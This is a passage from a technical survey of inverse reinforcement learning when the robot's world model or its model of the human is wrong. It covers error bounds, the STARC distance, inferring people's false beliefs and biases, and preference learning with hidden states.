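Here $V$ can be any function of the state. The penalty $\zeta$ is zero for actions the person takes and can be any non-negative number for actions she never takes. The formula closely resembles the earlier one for Boltzmann-rational people, except that the penalty replaces $\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

A robot with a wrong model has $\hat T$ in this formula instead of $T$. If $V$ and $\zeta$ stay the same, the result is a reward function $\hat r$ that fits the behaviour under the wrong model. It differs from $r$ by at most

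$$|r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)| \le \gamma\,\Bigl|\sum_{s'}\bigl(\hat T(s'\mid s,a) - T(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)V(s')\Bigr| + \text{policy error}.$$

The policy error equals $\zeta(s,a)$ if the robot wrongly thinks that the person takes an action she never takes, and zero otherwise.

The first term weights the model error by $V$, the value of the states concerned. Behaviour shows only how good an action is overall, so if the model gets the value of where the action leads wrong, the inferred reward shifts to compensate. Suppose the model moves 10% of the probability from one next state to another. If both are worth 5 to Alice, this has no effect. If one is worth 5 and the other −15, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the inferred reward for the action is off by $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 20 = 1.8$. So the model can be quite wrong about which part of the carpet Alice will step on without distorting her inferred goals, but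 the same error about the vase would distort them.

No value exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so for $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the model contributes at most $9d$ to the error in any single reward. When a robot acts on the inferred reward over a long run, errors of $9d$ per step add up to $90d$ after discounting. The right policy can then look worse by up to $90d$ and a wrong one better by as much, so the robot can lose up to $180d$ by choosing the wrong one. Metelli and colleagues show that the errors that matter are those in states and actions often visited by either the truly best policy or the policy trained on the inferred reward.

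However, the theorem only establishes that *some* reward function close to the true one fits the wrong model. An algorithm may choose a different one, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which belongs to every feasible set. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also notes that a reward function can lie between −1 and 1 under the true model while its counterpart under the estimated model goes outside that range. An algorithm that allows only rewards between −1 and 1 would then exclude the counterpart on which the theorem relies.

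Using the reward in another environment requires a strong extra assumption. Metelli and colleagues assume that any reward function that explains the person's behaviour in the first environment would also explain it in the second. They consider this assumption unavoidable because a person who acts optimally shows only which action is best, not how much worse the others are.

Later papers keep the same structure and try to shrink the terms. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to teams of robots and adds rotated and mirrored copies of the recordings to the data. It proves that adding these copies never raises the bound, provided that the world has the corresponding symmetries. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) derives a bound with one term for errors in the estimated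 long-run values and another for errors in the estimated policy. The bound holds only if the recordings cover the relevant states and actions, and it gets weaker as coverage gets worse.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a better model of the person always leads to a better inferred reward. They describe the reward by a set of parameters $\theta$, such as the value of reaching a goal, and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They measure the error in the robot's model of the person with the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the person's true choice probabilities and those the robot assumes, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree.

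Their first theorem concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any recorded actions and any assumed model, they construct a person who chooses almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest value that the range of reward parameters permits, so it can be arbitrarily large if that range is unbounded.

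The construction works because each recorded action is a single point on the scale. In their example, actions run from 0 to 1, and a higher $\theta$ makes higher actions more rewarding. The robot sees one action, at 1, and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. In fact $\theta$ is close to 0, and the person chose 1 because she weights a tiny interval around it a billion times too heavily. The interval is so narrow that this hardly changes her overall choice probabilities, but the robot's only observation falls inside it. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unrealistic, because her bias has to fit the data the robot happens to collect. A wrong world model also seems unlikely to produce such a bias.

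Their second theorem excludes such cases and gives a bound that is linear in the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta - \theta\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KL divergence}\bigr].$$

The left side is an average over possible datasets, and the right side is an average over the states the person visits. The theorem requires the choice probabilities to be *strongly log-concave* in $\theta$. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against $\theta$, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least $c$. Once an action starts becoming less likely as $\theta$ rises, it can't become more likely again at higher values. Hong and colleagues found that this condition fails on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

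Taken literally, the condition also fails in any state where the reward doesn't affect the person's choices, such as a lava square she can't leave, because the curve is flat there. The proof only needs the average over all recorded choices to bend, so it still holds with a few such states. But when most choices reveal little about the reward, $c$ is small and the bound is weak. This is why the linear bound is consistent with the bridge example, where $c$ is proportional to the square of the predicted risk. A model that underestimates the risk tenfold makes the bound roughly a hundred times weaker.

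For wrong dynamics, Hong and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. They present this as a result about people with false beliefs, but only the difference between the two sets of dynamics enters the proof, so it applies equally if the person is right and the robot's model is wrong.

The constant in the bound is very large. The gridworlds have five actions, $\gamma = 0.98$ and a largest reward of 3, so the bound allows a KL divergence of up to $75{,}000\,d$ and a squared reward error of up to $150{,}000\,d/c$. The true parameter was 3 and the robot searched between 1 and 4, so the squared error could never exceed 4. For a mismatch of $d = 0.1$, the bound would be informative only if $c$ were above 3,750. Because the bound is on the *squared* error, dividing the mismatch by 100 divides the bound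 on the error itself by only 10. The theorem is a reason to expect better models to give better reward estimates, but it doesn't provide a usable tolerance for model error.

### Experiments with simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues simulated a person in three gridworlds, each eight squares by four. She could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of her moves went in an unintended direction, sometimes into lava. They made her underestimate this risk by varying amounts, while the robot assumed that she knew the true figure. In all three layouts, small KL divergences led to small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same error in the dynamics caused a larger reward error in one layout than in the others. It also changed the person's behaviour more in that layout, so the KL divergence predicted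 the reward error better than the dynamics error did.

In the video game Lunar Lander, the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to use 10,000 recorded observations to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others hadn't finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern.

Ten people also played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all ten, then had the robot infer the pad's position by assuming that people played according to various mixtures of this policy and a near-optimal one. The inferred position became more accurate as the imitation policy's share of the mixture increased.

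This evidence is encouraging but limited. The mixtures moved directly towards the right answer, whereas a real attempt to improve a model may fix one error and introduce another. The experiment also varied the robot's model of how people play, not its model of the spacecraft. Most importantly, each task had only one unknown number. The robot already knew that the person wanted to reach the goal or the pad and only had to infer how much the goal was worth or where the pad was, so it couldn't have concluded that the person wanted to crash.

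### The STARC distance

The squared distance used by Hong and colleagues can be misleading. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for drinking tea are very close together but lead to opposite choices, while rewards of 1 and 1,000 are far apart but favour the same option. Skalse and Abate therefore use the *STARC distance*, which compares how two reward functions rank policies. It takes three steps:

1. For each reward function, consider all the functions that differ from it only by potential shaping or by *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average (S′ is the symbol for the next state). Pick the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. Call it $c(R)$.
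2. Divide $c(R)$ by its length, the square root of that sum, to get $s(R)$. If $c(R)$ is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results: $\tfrac12\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2)\rVert$.

The distance is 0 if both functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. A reward function that treats all policies as equally good has a distance of 0.5 from every function that doesn't. Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal reward functions, but by their formula a right angle gives 0.71 and 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

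In any given environment, the worst-case loss from acting on the wrong reward, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. However, the distance depends on the transition function and the discount factor, so two reward functions can count as identical in one environment and as opposites in another.

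### Why any mismatch can be too much

S′-redistribution can turn a tiny error in the model into a reversed preference. Suppose Alice can press a button that lights a green or a red lamp with equal probability. She gets 1 from either colour and 0 if she doesn't press. The robot's model puts the probability of green at 49% instead of 50%. It sees how often she presses and correctly works out that pressing must be worth 1 to her on average. But many pairs of rewards have that average under its model, including these two:

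| Reward for green | Reward for red | Average if green has 49% (robot's model) | Average if green has 50% (real world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −101 | 99 | 1 | −1 |

Both reward functions explain Alice's behaviour perfectly under the robot's model. If the robot settles on the second, it will conclude that pressing the real button is bad for her and may try to stop her. A more accurate model doesn't remove the problem. If the robot gives green a probability of 49.9%, rewards of −1,001 and 999 have the same effect.

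Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment, if the assumed dynamics differ from the true ones at all, even for one action in one state, then for any threshold below 0.5 there is no guarantee that the inferred reward is within that STARC distance of the true one. Their theorem covers every model of behaviour that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, including the three standard ones.

The number 0.5 comes from an argument in Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The two rewards in the table are at distance 1 in the real world, because one favours pressing the button and the other favours leaving it alone. Whatever Alice's true reward is, it must therefore be at least 0.5 away from one of them. Unless the robot has some other reason to choose between the two, it may choose that one.

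Another of their examples uses a grid where movement is either exact or slippery. On the slippery grid, a step to the right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and steps in the other directions slip in the same way. One person gets a reward of 1 for any movement that goes at least partly right and −1 for any that goes at least partly left. Another might get −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal movement to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, both get 1 on average from trying to go right and −1 from trying to go left, so they behave identically. On the exact grid, where nobody moves diagonally, they want to go in opposite directions.

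A wrong discount factor causes the same problem. Suppose a route passes through a café, and we add 99 to the reward for entering and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving one step later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two changes cancel exactly. With $\gamma = 0.98$, they leave a bonus of 1 for going through the café, and scaling up both changes would increase the bonus. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factors differ at all, the reward error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, as long as actions affect what happens next. By contrast, an error in the temperature of a Boltzmann-rational person does not change the inferred ranking.

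They also prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy. A person with a reward of 0.001 for tea and a person with a reward of −0.001 both choose almost at random, so a slight error in the observed frequencies is enough to make one look like the other. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't help, because a reward function can consist of a large part that has no effect on any choice and a tiny part that determines every choice.

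### Closest fit and worst fit

These results are compatible because they answer different questions:

| Result | What it limits | Rewards it covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viano and colleagues | performance lost in the learner's environment | bounded, dependent on the state only | $90d$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Metelli and colleagues | gap between the true reward and the nearest one that fits | bounded, dependent on state and action | $9d$ per entry at $\gamma = 0.9$, plus policy error |
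| Hong and colleagues | average squared error in the parameters | parameters with a unique best fit and log-concave choices | proportional to the KL divergence |
| Skalse and Abate | worst-case STARC distance | all | no guarantee below 0.5 |

In the button example, the true reward of 1 for either colour fits the robot's model, but so does a reward of −101 for one colour and 99 for the other, which is among the worst that fit. Metelli and colleagues' theorem concerns the fitting reward nearest to the true one, and Skalse and Abate's concerns the worst. The reward a real algorithm returns depends on how it chooses among those that fit equally well. Many algorithms favour small or simple rewards, which would favour the true reward here, but neither theorem covers that choice.

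Hong and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that only one set of parameters fits the data best. This was reasonable in their experiments, where they fit a single number to all the data. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is false in most real cases, that log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that the squared distance can be small for rewards with opposite rankings. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They measure the distance between parameters because a robot may use the inferred reward in an environment nobody has specified yet, and in some environments even a small difference in the reward would cause a large loss.

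The pessimistic theorem doesn't show how often large errors occur, because a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, even if nearly all other pairs are harmless. It also assumes unlimited data. Skalse and Abate didn't run experiments, and they suggest studying empirically how much damage misspecification does. Large errors don't always need strange rewards, though. In the bridge example, the only unknown was an ordinary dislike of cold water.

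### Restricting the rewards

An engineer can try to exclude the harmful answers in advance by having the robot consider only rewards between −10 and 10 for each colour. Every pair of rewards that fits its 49% model then gives pressing the real button an average value between about 0.82 and 1.18, so the robot always gets the sign right. With a 49.9% model, the range narrows to about 0.98 to 1.02. With these limits, the error is proportional to the mismatch, as in the optimistic theorems.

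Limiting what the reward can depend on is less reliable. If it depends only on the state and the action, different outcomes can't have separate rewards, so S′-redistribution is impossible. But the formula for the feasible set still contains an arbitrary function $V$. If $V$ cancels out under the robot's model, it usually leaves a remainder of $\gamma\sum_{s'}(T-\hat T)V$ in the real world, and a large enough $V$ can make this remainder large even when the mismatch is tiny. Bounding the error therefore also requires some limit on size, or a short list of features.

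*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a positive result for such a class, with a fixed set of parameters and a limit on their size. If a person doesn't behave exactly as the robot assumes, but a reward close to her true one would still explain her behaviour, the learned reward works about as well under new dynamics as that nearby reward would, apart from the usual error due to limited data. A person who makes more random mistakes than the robot expects can meet this condition, because she behaves the same as someone with proportionally smaller rewards. The condition may fail when the world model is wrong. On the bridge, the only cost of falling that explained Alice's choices under a predicted risk of 2% was 190, far from the true cost of 10.

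A restriction can also be probabilistic. Skalse and Abate point out that if a set of simple reward functions very probably contains the true one, and the algorithm always picks from that set, then a guarantee that holds within the set holds with high probability overall. This argument still requires proving the guarantee for that set and showing that people's real goals are likely to be in it.

If the true reward lies outside the set, the robot has to attribute the person's behaviour to a reward inside it. In Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, entering lava earned nothing and only the value of the goal could vary, so a person who settled for the waypoint because they were terrified of lava would have looked like someone who didn't care much about the goal. The limit of 10 on the button carries a similar risk, because it excludes anyone with a great deal at stake. Someone might lose 99 if the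 red lamp lights and gain 101 if the green one does. She would press the button exactly as often as Alice, and a robot limited to rewards between −10 and 10 would never discover how much the colour matters to her.

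## When the human's own beliefs about the world are wrong

A robot that knows exactly how risky the bridge is will still misread Alice if she misjudges the risk. As before, the bridge drops her in the river on 20% of crossings, a fall costs her 10, a safe crossing is worth 10 and the road is worth 8. Alice chooses according to the risk she believes in, while the robot interprets her choices using the true one:

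| Risk Alice believes in | Trips on which she crosses | Cost of falling the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | −5 |
| 20% (correct) | 12% | 10 |
| 30% | 2% | 20 |

An overconfident Alice crosses on 73% of trips. Someone who knew the real risk would do that only if she liked falling in the river, so the robot concludes that Alice likes it. If Alice is overcautious, she seems to the robot to mind the water twice as much as she really does. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give an everyday example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that she foresaw this has to conclude that she wanted to finish late.

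Suppose the robot learns that Alice puts the risk at 5%. If it uses that figure to interpret her choices, it correctly infers that she values ending up in the water at −10. If it then uses the true risk of 20% to predict what will happen to her, it values the bridge at 6 and the road at 8, and it can warn her. A robot that used 5% for both purposes would infer her preferences correctly but would value the bridge at 9 and send her across. A robot that used 20% for both would also value the bridge at 9, because it would wrongly infer that she enjoys the water.

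### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

If the robot already knows what Alice wants, it can learn what she believes by watching her. Suppose she has told the robot that on hot days she doesn't mind falling in. A fall then costs her only the missed reward of 10. She crosses on 82% of hot days, which implies that she puts the risk at 5%. The robot can then apply this 5% estimate to ordinary days and calculate the cost of falling, which is 10.

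Reddy and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm:

1. Record the person's actions on several tasks whose reward functions $r_i$ are known.
2. Give each task its own table or network of long-run values $Q_i$, and give all the tasks one shared set of believed dynamics $T_B$. Adjust both to minimise

$$-\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)}\log \pi_i(a\mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\Bigl(Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'}T_B(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[r_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\bigr]\Bigr)^2.$$

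3. Hold $T_B$ fixed and use it in the soft Bellman equation to infer rewards on new tasks.

The first term in the formula is small when the values predict the person's recorded actions. The second is small when those values follow from the known rewards and the proposed beliefs. The constant $\rho$ sets how strictly the values must follow from them.

One known task is not enough, because the algorithm could fit any behaviour on it with a model in which the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Using several tasks with goals in different places rules that out. Reddy and colleagues also tried a second safeguard, which assumes that the person expects each action to do what some real action does. Under this assumption, she might confuse two buttons but would not expect a button to teleport her.

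The first test of the method used a simulated user in a 7-by-7 grid, where any square could be the target. The user's four direction keys were scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move her down, but she planned as if they worked normally. The method's estimate of her beliefs became more accurate as the number of known tasks grew. Her beliefs were harder to learn when the scrambling differed from one part of the grid to another. Ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the user's rewards when given the true dynamics, but recovered them accurately when given the estimated beliefs instead.

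Another simulated user steered an object as if it had no inertia, so she kept overshooting the target. Reddy and colleagues based her on a classic finding in cognitive science that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects will move. The algorithm correctly learned from 49 known tasks that she expected the object to stop as soon as she released the key.

Twelve people then played a version of Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. Each played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The algorithm compared 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. To assist a player, a program worked out what she expected each key press to do and took the action whose real effect was closest to that. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often ($p < 0.0001$ for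 both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that a wrong model of the game can predict people's actions better than the right one. It is weaker evidence about goal inference, because the human study tested assistance and nobody inferred a reward from the players' actions. It also doesn't prove that the players held false beliefs. Slow reactions would also make someone play as if the game were slower, and Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because that is easier.

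### Inferring wishes and beliefs together

Often the person's goal is not known for any task. Herman and colleagues describe this problem as having three unknowns: the reward, the person's believed dynamics $T_B$ and the true dynamics $T$. The log-likelihood of a recording is the sum of the log-probability of the person's choices, which depends on the reward and $T_B$, and the log-probability of the outcomes, which depends on $T$. Because the traveller in their experiments knew the terrain perfectly, the outcome of every step was also evidence about what the traveller believed. If $T_B$ and $T$ can differ, outcomes are evidence only about $T$, so the agent has to infer both the person's beliefs and her reward from her choices.

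Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that choices alone can't separate a human's reward from their beliefs about the world, $T_B$. A change in the reward can offset any change in $T_B$ so that every choice stays the same, just as it can make up for an error in the robot's own model. Reddy and colleagues saw the practical effect in their grid experiment. A version of Herman and colleagues' method that learned rewards and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first on known tasks.

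Wei and colleagues respond with a prior on how accurate the person's beliefs are. Their algorithm maximises the average of

$$\log\pi(a\mid s) + \lambda\log T_B(s'\mid s,a)$$

over the recorded steps. A large $\lambda$ expresses confidence that the person knows how the world works, and it pulls $T_B$ towards the observed outcomes. Wei and colleagues liken Herman and colleagues' method to a $\lambda$ near zero and argue that it can't in general recover the reward. The criticism is fair for the general problem with three unknowns. In the experiments that Herman and colleagues ran, though, $T_B$ and $T$ were the same, which makes their objective identical to this one with $\lambda = 1$.

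A small grid shows what the prior does. An expert walks from one corner of a five-by-five grid to the opposite one, and the reward takes the form of a probability that each square is her target. The correct answer gives the far corner a probability of 1:

| Method | Probability given to the true target |
|---|---|
| Dynamics learned first, then held fixed | 0.36 |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 0.21 |
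| Joint, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.43 |
| Joint, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.41 |

All four methods ranked the right corner highest. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the learned dynamics contained many diagonal moves, which the grid doesn't allow, and most of them pointed towards the target. The algorithm had wrongly attributed part of the expert's behaviour to a belief that she could move diagonally.

Wei and colleagues also tested two versions of their method on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using three datasets for each robot and ten expert recordings. Their methods beat four others in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. They clearly lost only on a HalfCheetah dataset with poor coverage of the expert's behaviour. When $\lambda$ is large, the algorithm fits the dynamics to the data where data exist and makes the dynamics unfavourable to the learner elsewhere.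 The learner therefore avoids unfamiliar states without a separate uncertainty penalty.

These results concern how well the robots performed, and the demonstrators were experts whose behaviour gave no reason to suspect false beliefs. On the bridge, the prior would not help the robot discover that Alice is wrong. Every believed risk above zero explains her choices perfectly when combined with some penalty for falling, so the first term in the objective is the same for all of them. The second term is largest when the believed risk equals the observed share of falls, which is 20%. For any $\lambda$ above zero, the robot therefore concludes that Alice knows the risk and likes the water. Wei and colleagues leave finding priors that suit biased demonstrators to future work.

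### What behaviour alone cannot settle

People also forget things, give in to temptation and plan only a few steps ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cover all such errors at once by describing a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The robot sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy when paired with a suitable planner. Suppose Alice always takes the road. She may want to stay dry and plan sensibly, but these explanations fit just as well:

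- She wants nothing, and her planner produces "take the road" whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward for each thing she does at the moment she does it, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- She gets a penalty for each of those things, and always takes the worst option.

The proof takes one line, since a planner that ignores the reward fits any policy. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program can also produce the policy with a little extra code, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Programs for the three odd explanations are only a few lines longer than the one for the policy, which makes these explanations nearly as simple as any can be. Negating a sensible reward and replacing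 the planner that maximises it with one that minimises it also adds almost nothing to the length, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what Alice wants from the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. They cite evidence that people disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, about what counts as rational. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make the right explanation the shortest.

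Assuming that a person plans sensibly and errs only in her beliefs narrows the possible goals but still leaves too many. An Alice who crosses on 73% of trips can't like falling in by more than 9, because she would then cross too often even if she were sure she would fall. But any cost above −9 fits with some believed risk. With Reddy and colleagues' scrambled keys, the inferred goal can be completely reversed, because a person who presses "left" may want to go left, or she may want to go right and have the keys confused.

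Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation can't supply. They point out that people judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

### How far added assumptions help

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested several such assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks, which is plausible for variations of one task but, they note, less so for different tasks. This assumption isn't enough alone, because a person who consistently seeks the worst outcome also plans the same way every time. So they added either some tasks with known goals or the assumption that the person is close to optimal.

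They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan on random 14-by-14 grids, then used it to infer rewards from their behaviour. Some of these people were overconfident, meaning that they overestimated the chance that a step would have its likeliest result. Others were underconfident. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot could collect by acting on what each method inferred:

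| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann-rational | Learn from known goals | Learn, starting near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, with random mistakes | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Underconfident, with random mistakes | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| Average over all 12 kinds of person | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

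Both learning methods did better on average than either fixed assumption. But for overconfident people, learning from known goals did worse than the better fixed assumption, so its main advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which assumption to choose. An imitated planner is also less accurate than an exact one. When people made no random mistakes, a robot with an exact planner that assumed their beliefs were correct collected 97.5% of the maximum for overconfident people and 98.9% for underconfident ones. False beliefs did little harm here, probably because people misjudged the route but still headed for the best square, and the robot only had to identify that square. The bridge example is harder because the robot has to learn how much Alice minds the hazard.

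When the researchers removed the near-optimal starting point and gave the network no known goals, the robot collected only 2.6% of the maximum reward. But this version predicted an optimal person's moves on new maps with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. It predicted behaviour better despite having learned almost nothing about the goal, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

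A stronger assumption is that the robot knows what kind of mistake the person makes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write two common errors about the world as changes to the transition function:

$$T_{\text{control}}(s'\mid s,a) \propto T(s'\mid s,a)^n, \qquad T_{\text{optimism}}(s'\mid s,a)\propto T(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\omega\,(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s'))}.$$

When $n$ is above 1, people overestimate how reliably their actions work, which psychologists call the illusion of control. When $\omega$ is above 0, people overestimate the chance of outcomes they want. Each formula has only one unknown number, so the robot has far fewer explanations to choose from.

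On the bridge, setting $n = 2$ turns a risk of 20% into a believed risk of about 6%. If Alice believes the risk is 5%, a robot that assumes $n = 2$ infers a cost of 7, which is much closer to the true cost of 10 than the −5 it would infer if it assumed her belief was correct. The approximation has to be reasonably good, since assuming $n = 3$ gives a cost of 55.

Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 small random environments, where the robot had to identify one of 64 reward functions. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could leave the robot worse off than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, assuming the right bias with the wrong strength gave much better results than assuming noise. However, each simulated person had exactly one bias, while real people have several at once, some of which psychologists may not know about.

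When the robot knew the bias exactly, some biased people revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational ones, and optimists revealed the most. In a grid with a hole in the ice, a rational person backed away from the hole whatever her goal was, while an optimist took the risk and headed for the larger reward. But optimism is a problem for Reddy and colleagues' method because an optimist's beliefs depend on what she wants, so beliefs the robot learns on one task may not hold on a task with a different goal.

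### How often people hold false beliefs, and for how long

Reddy and colleagues' method also assumes that a person's beliefs stay fixed, which is reasonable for someone with practice but not for a beginner. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players must discover without instructions. In 144 completed games, players accepted 15 false conclusions about the rules and later corrected 11 of them. One player believed that a shape had to enter another before its length could change, but later found that clicking its endpoint was enough. An observer who assumed that the player knew the rules might have thought the player wanted the shapes to overlap.

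The rate of one false conclusion in roughly ten games is probably an underestimate. The researchers analysed only games that people finished, which leaves out players whose mistakes kept them from finishing, and they could count only beliefs that players revealed in what they said and did. In 119 successful games by language-model agents, they counted 593 false conclusions, and the agents corrected 451 of them. The researchers caution that these agents' mistakes are easier to find because the agents write their beliefs down as explicit claims. Players also see the results of their actions at once in these games, and false beliefs may last longer where feedback is slow or rare. Alice can keep believing that a bridge is dangerous as long as she avoids it.

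Players more often had no explanation than accepted a wrong one. They said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule and couldn't explain it, and 57 times they hadn't yet worked out the goal of a level. On average, players recognised a rule about 91 actions after first triggering it. They took 37.5% of their actions at least partly to gather information. Standard IRL can't account for such actions because it assumes that the person already knows the dynamics. It would treat a button press made out of curiosity as evidence that the person wanted what the button did.

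## Reward learning from comparisons of estimated or imagined states

Alice can also tell the robot what she wants by judging its work. She watches two recordings and picks the one she likes better, which is often easier than demonstrating the job herself. The usual assumption about such answers is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If the two clips have total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ for her, she prefers the first with probability

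$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann-rational choice between two options. The robot looks for the reward function that makes her answers most probable.

If the robot can see every state in both clips, it doesn't need a world model to learn rewards from a comparison of them, because it only has to add up the rewards along each clip. A world model is involved when the robot has to estimate states it can't see, or when a model generated the clips.

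### Estimating hidden states

Suppose the robot carries a vase upstairs in a closed box and bumps into the banister. Such a bump breaks the vase 40% of the time. When the robot moves on, a broken vase rattles with probability 0.8 and an intact one with probability 0.2, and this one rattles. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is broken is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2}\approx 0.73.$$

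This is an example of a *belief*, a probability distribution over states the robot can't observe. If the risk from a bump is 10% instead of 40% in the robot's world model, the belief is 0.31.

Suppose Alice's reward for a broken vase is −4, and she compares this delivery with one that had no bump. If she uses the correct probability of a break, 0.73, she prefers the delivery without the bump with log-odds of $4\times0.73\approx2.9$, or 95% of the time. The robot puts the probability at 0.31, so to explain the same log-odds it infers a reward of about −9.5. As in the bridge example, the robot underestimates a risk and therefore overestimates how much she dreads it. More comparisons would not correct the estimate.

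On a longer journey, the robot updates its belief at every step with a *Bayesian filter*:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s).$$

The sum predicts the next state. The *observation model* $O$, which gives the probability of each observation in each state, then corrects the prediction. Errors in $T$ and $O$ enter at every update, and every update starts from a belief that may already be wrong.

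Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, follow these errors all the way to the inferred reward. They measure belief error by the share of probability that is in the wrong place, from 0 to 1. For models of the right general form whose parameters are slightly off, they prove that the expected belief error after $t$ steps is at most

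$$c\,\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha=(1-\kappa_T)(4-3\kappa_O).$$

Here $c$ is the error that each update adds, which is proportional to the errors in the parameters. The formula has the same form as the bound on compounding error in a rollout, with $\alpha$ in place of $L$.

The other two constants measure overlap between distributions. The overlap between two next-state distributions is the total probability they have in common, and $\kappa_T$ is the smallest such overlap over all pairs of current states and all actions. $\kappa_O$ is the equivalent for observations. When $\kappa_T$ is large, the next state depends little on the current one, so old errors in the belief about the state soon stop mattering. The *mixing condition* is that $\alpha$ is below 1, which keeps the belief error bounded over any length of time.

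Zolnouri and Cayci give an example with four states, where $\kappa_T=0.71$ and $\kappa_O=0.32$, so $\alpha\approx0.88$. If each update adds an error of 0.01, the bound is about 0.06 after ten steps and never exceeds 0.085.

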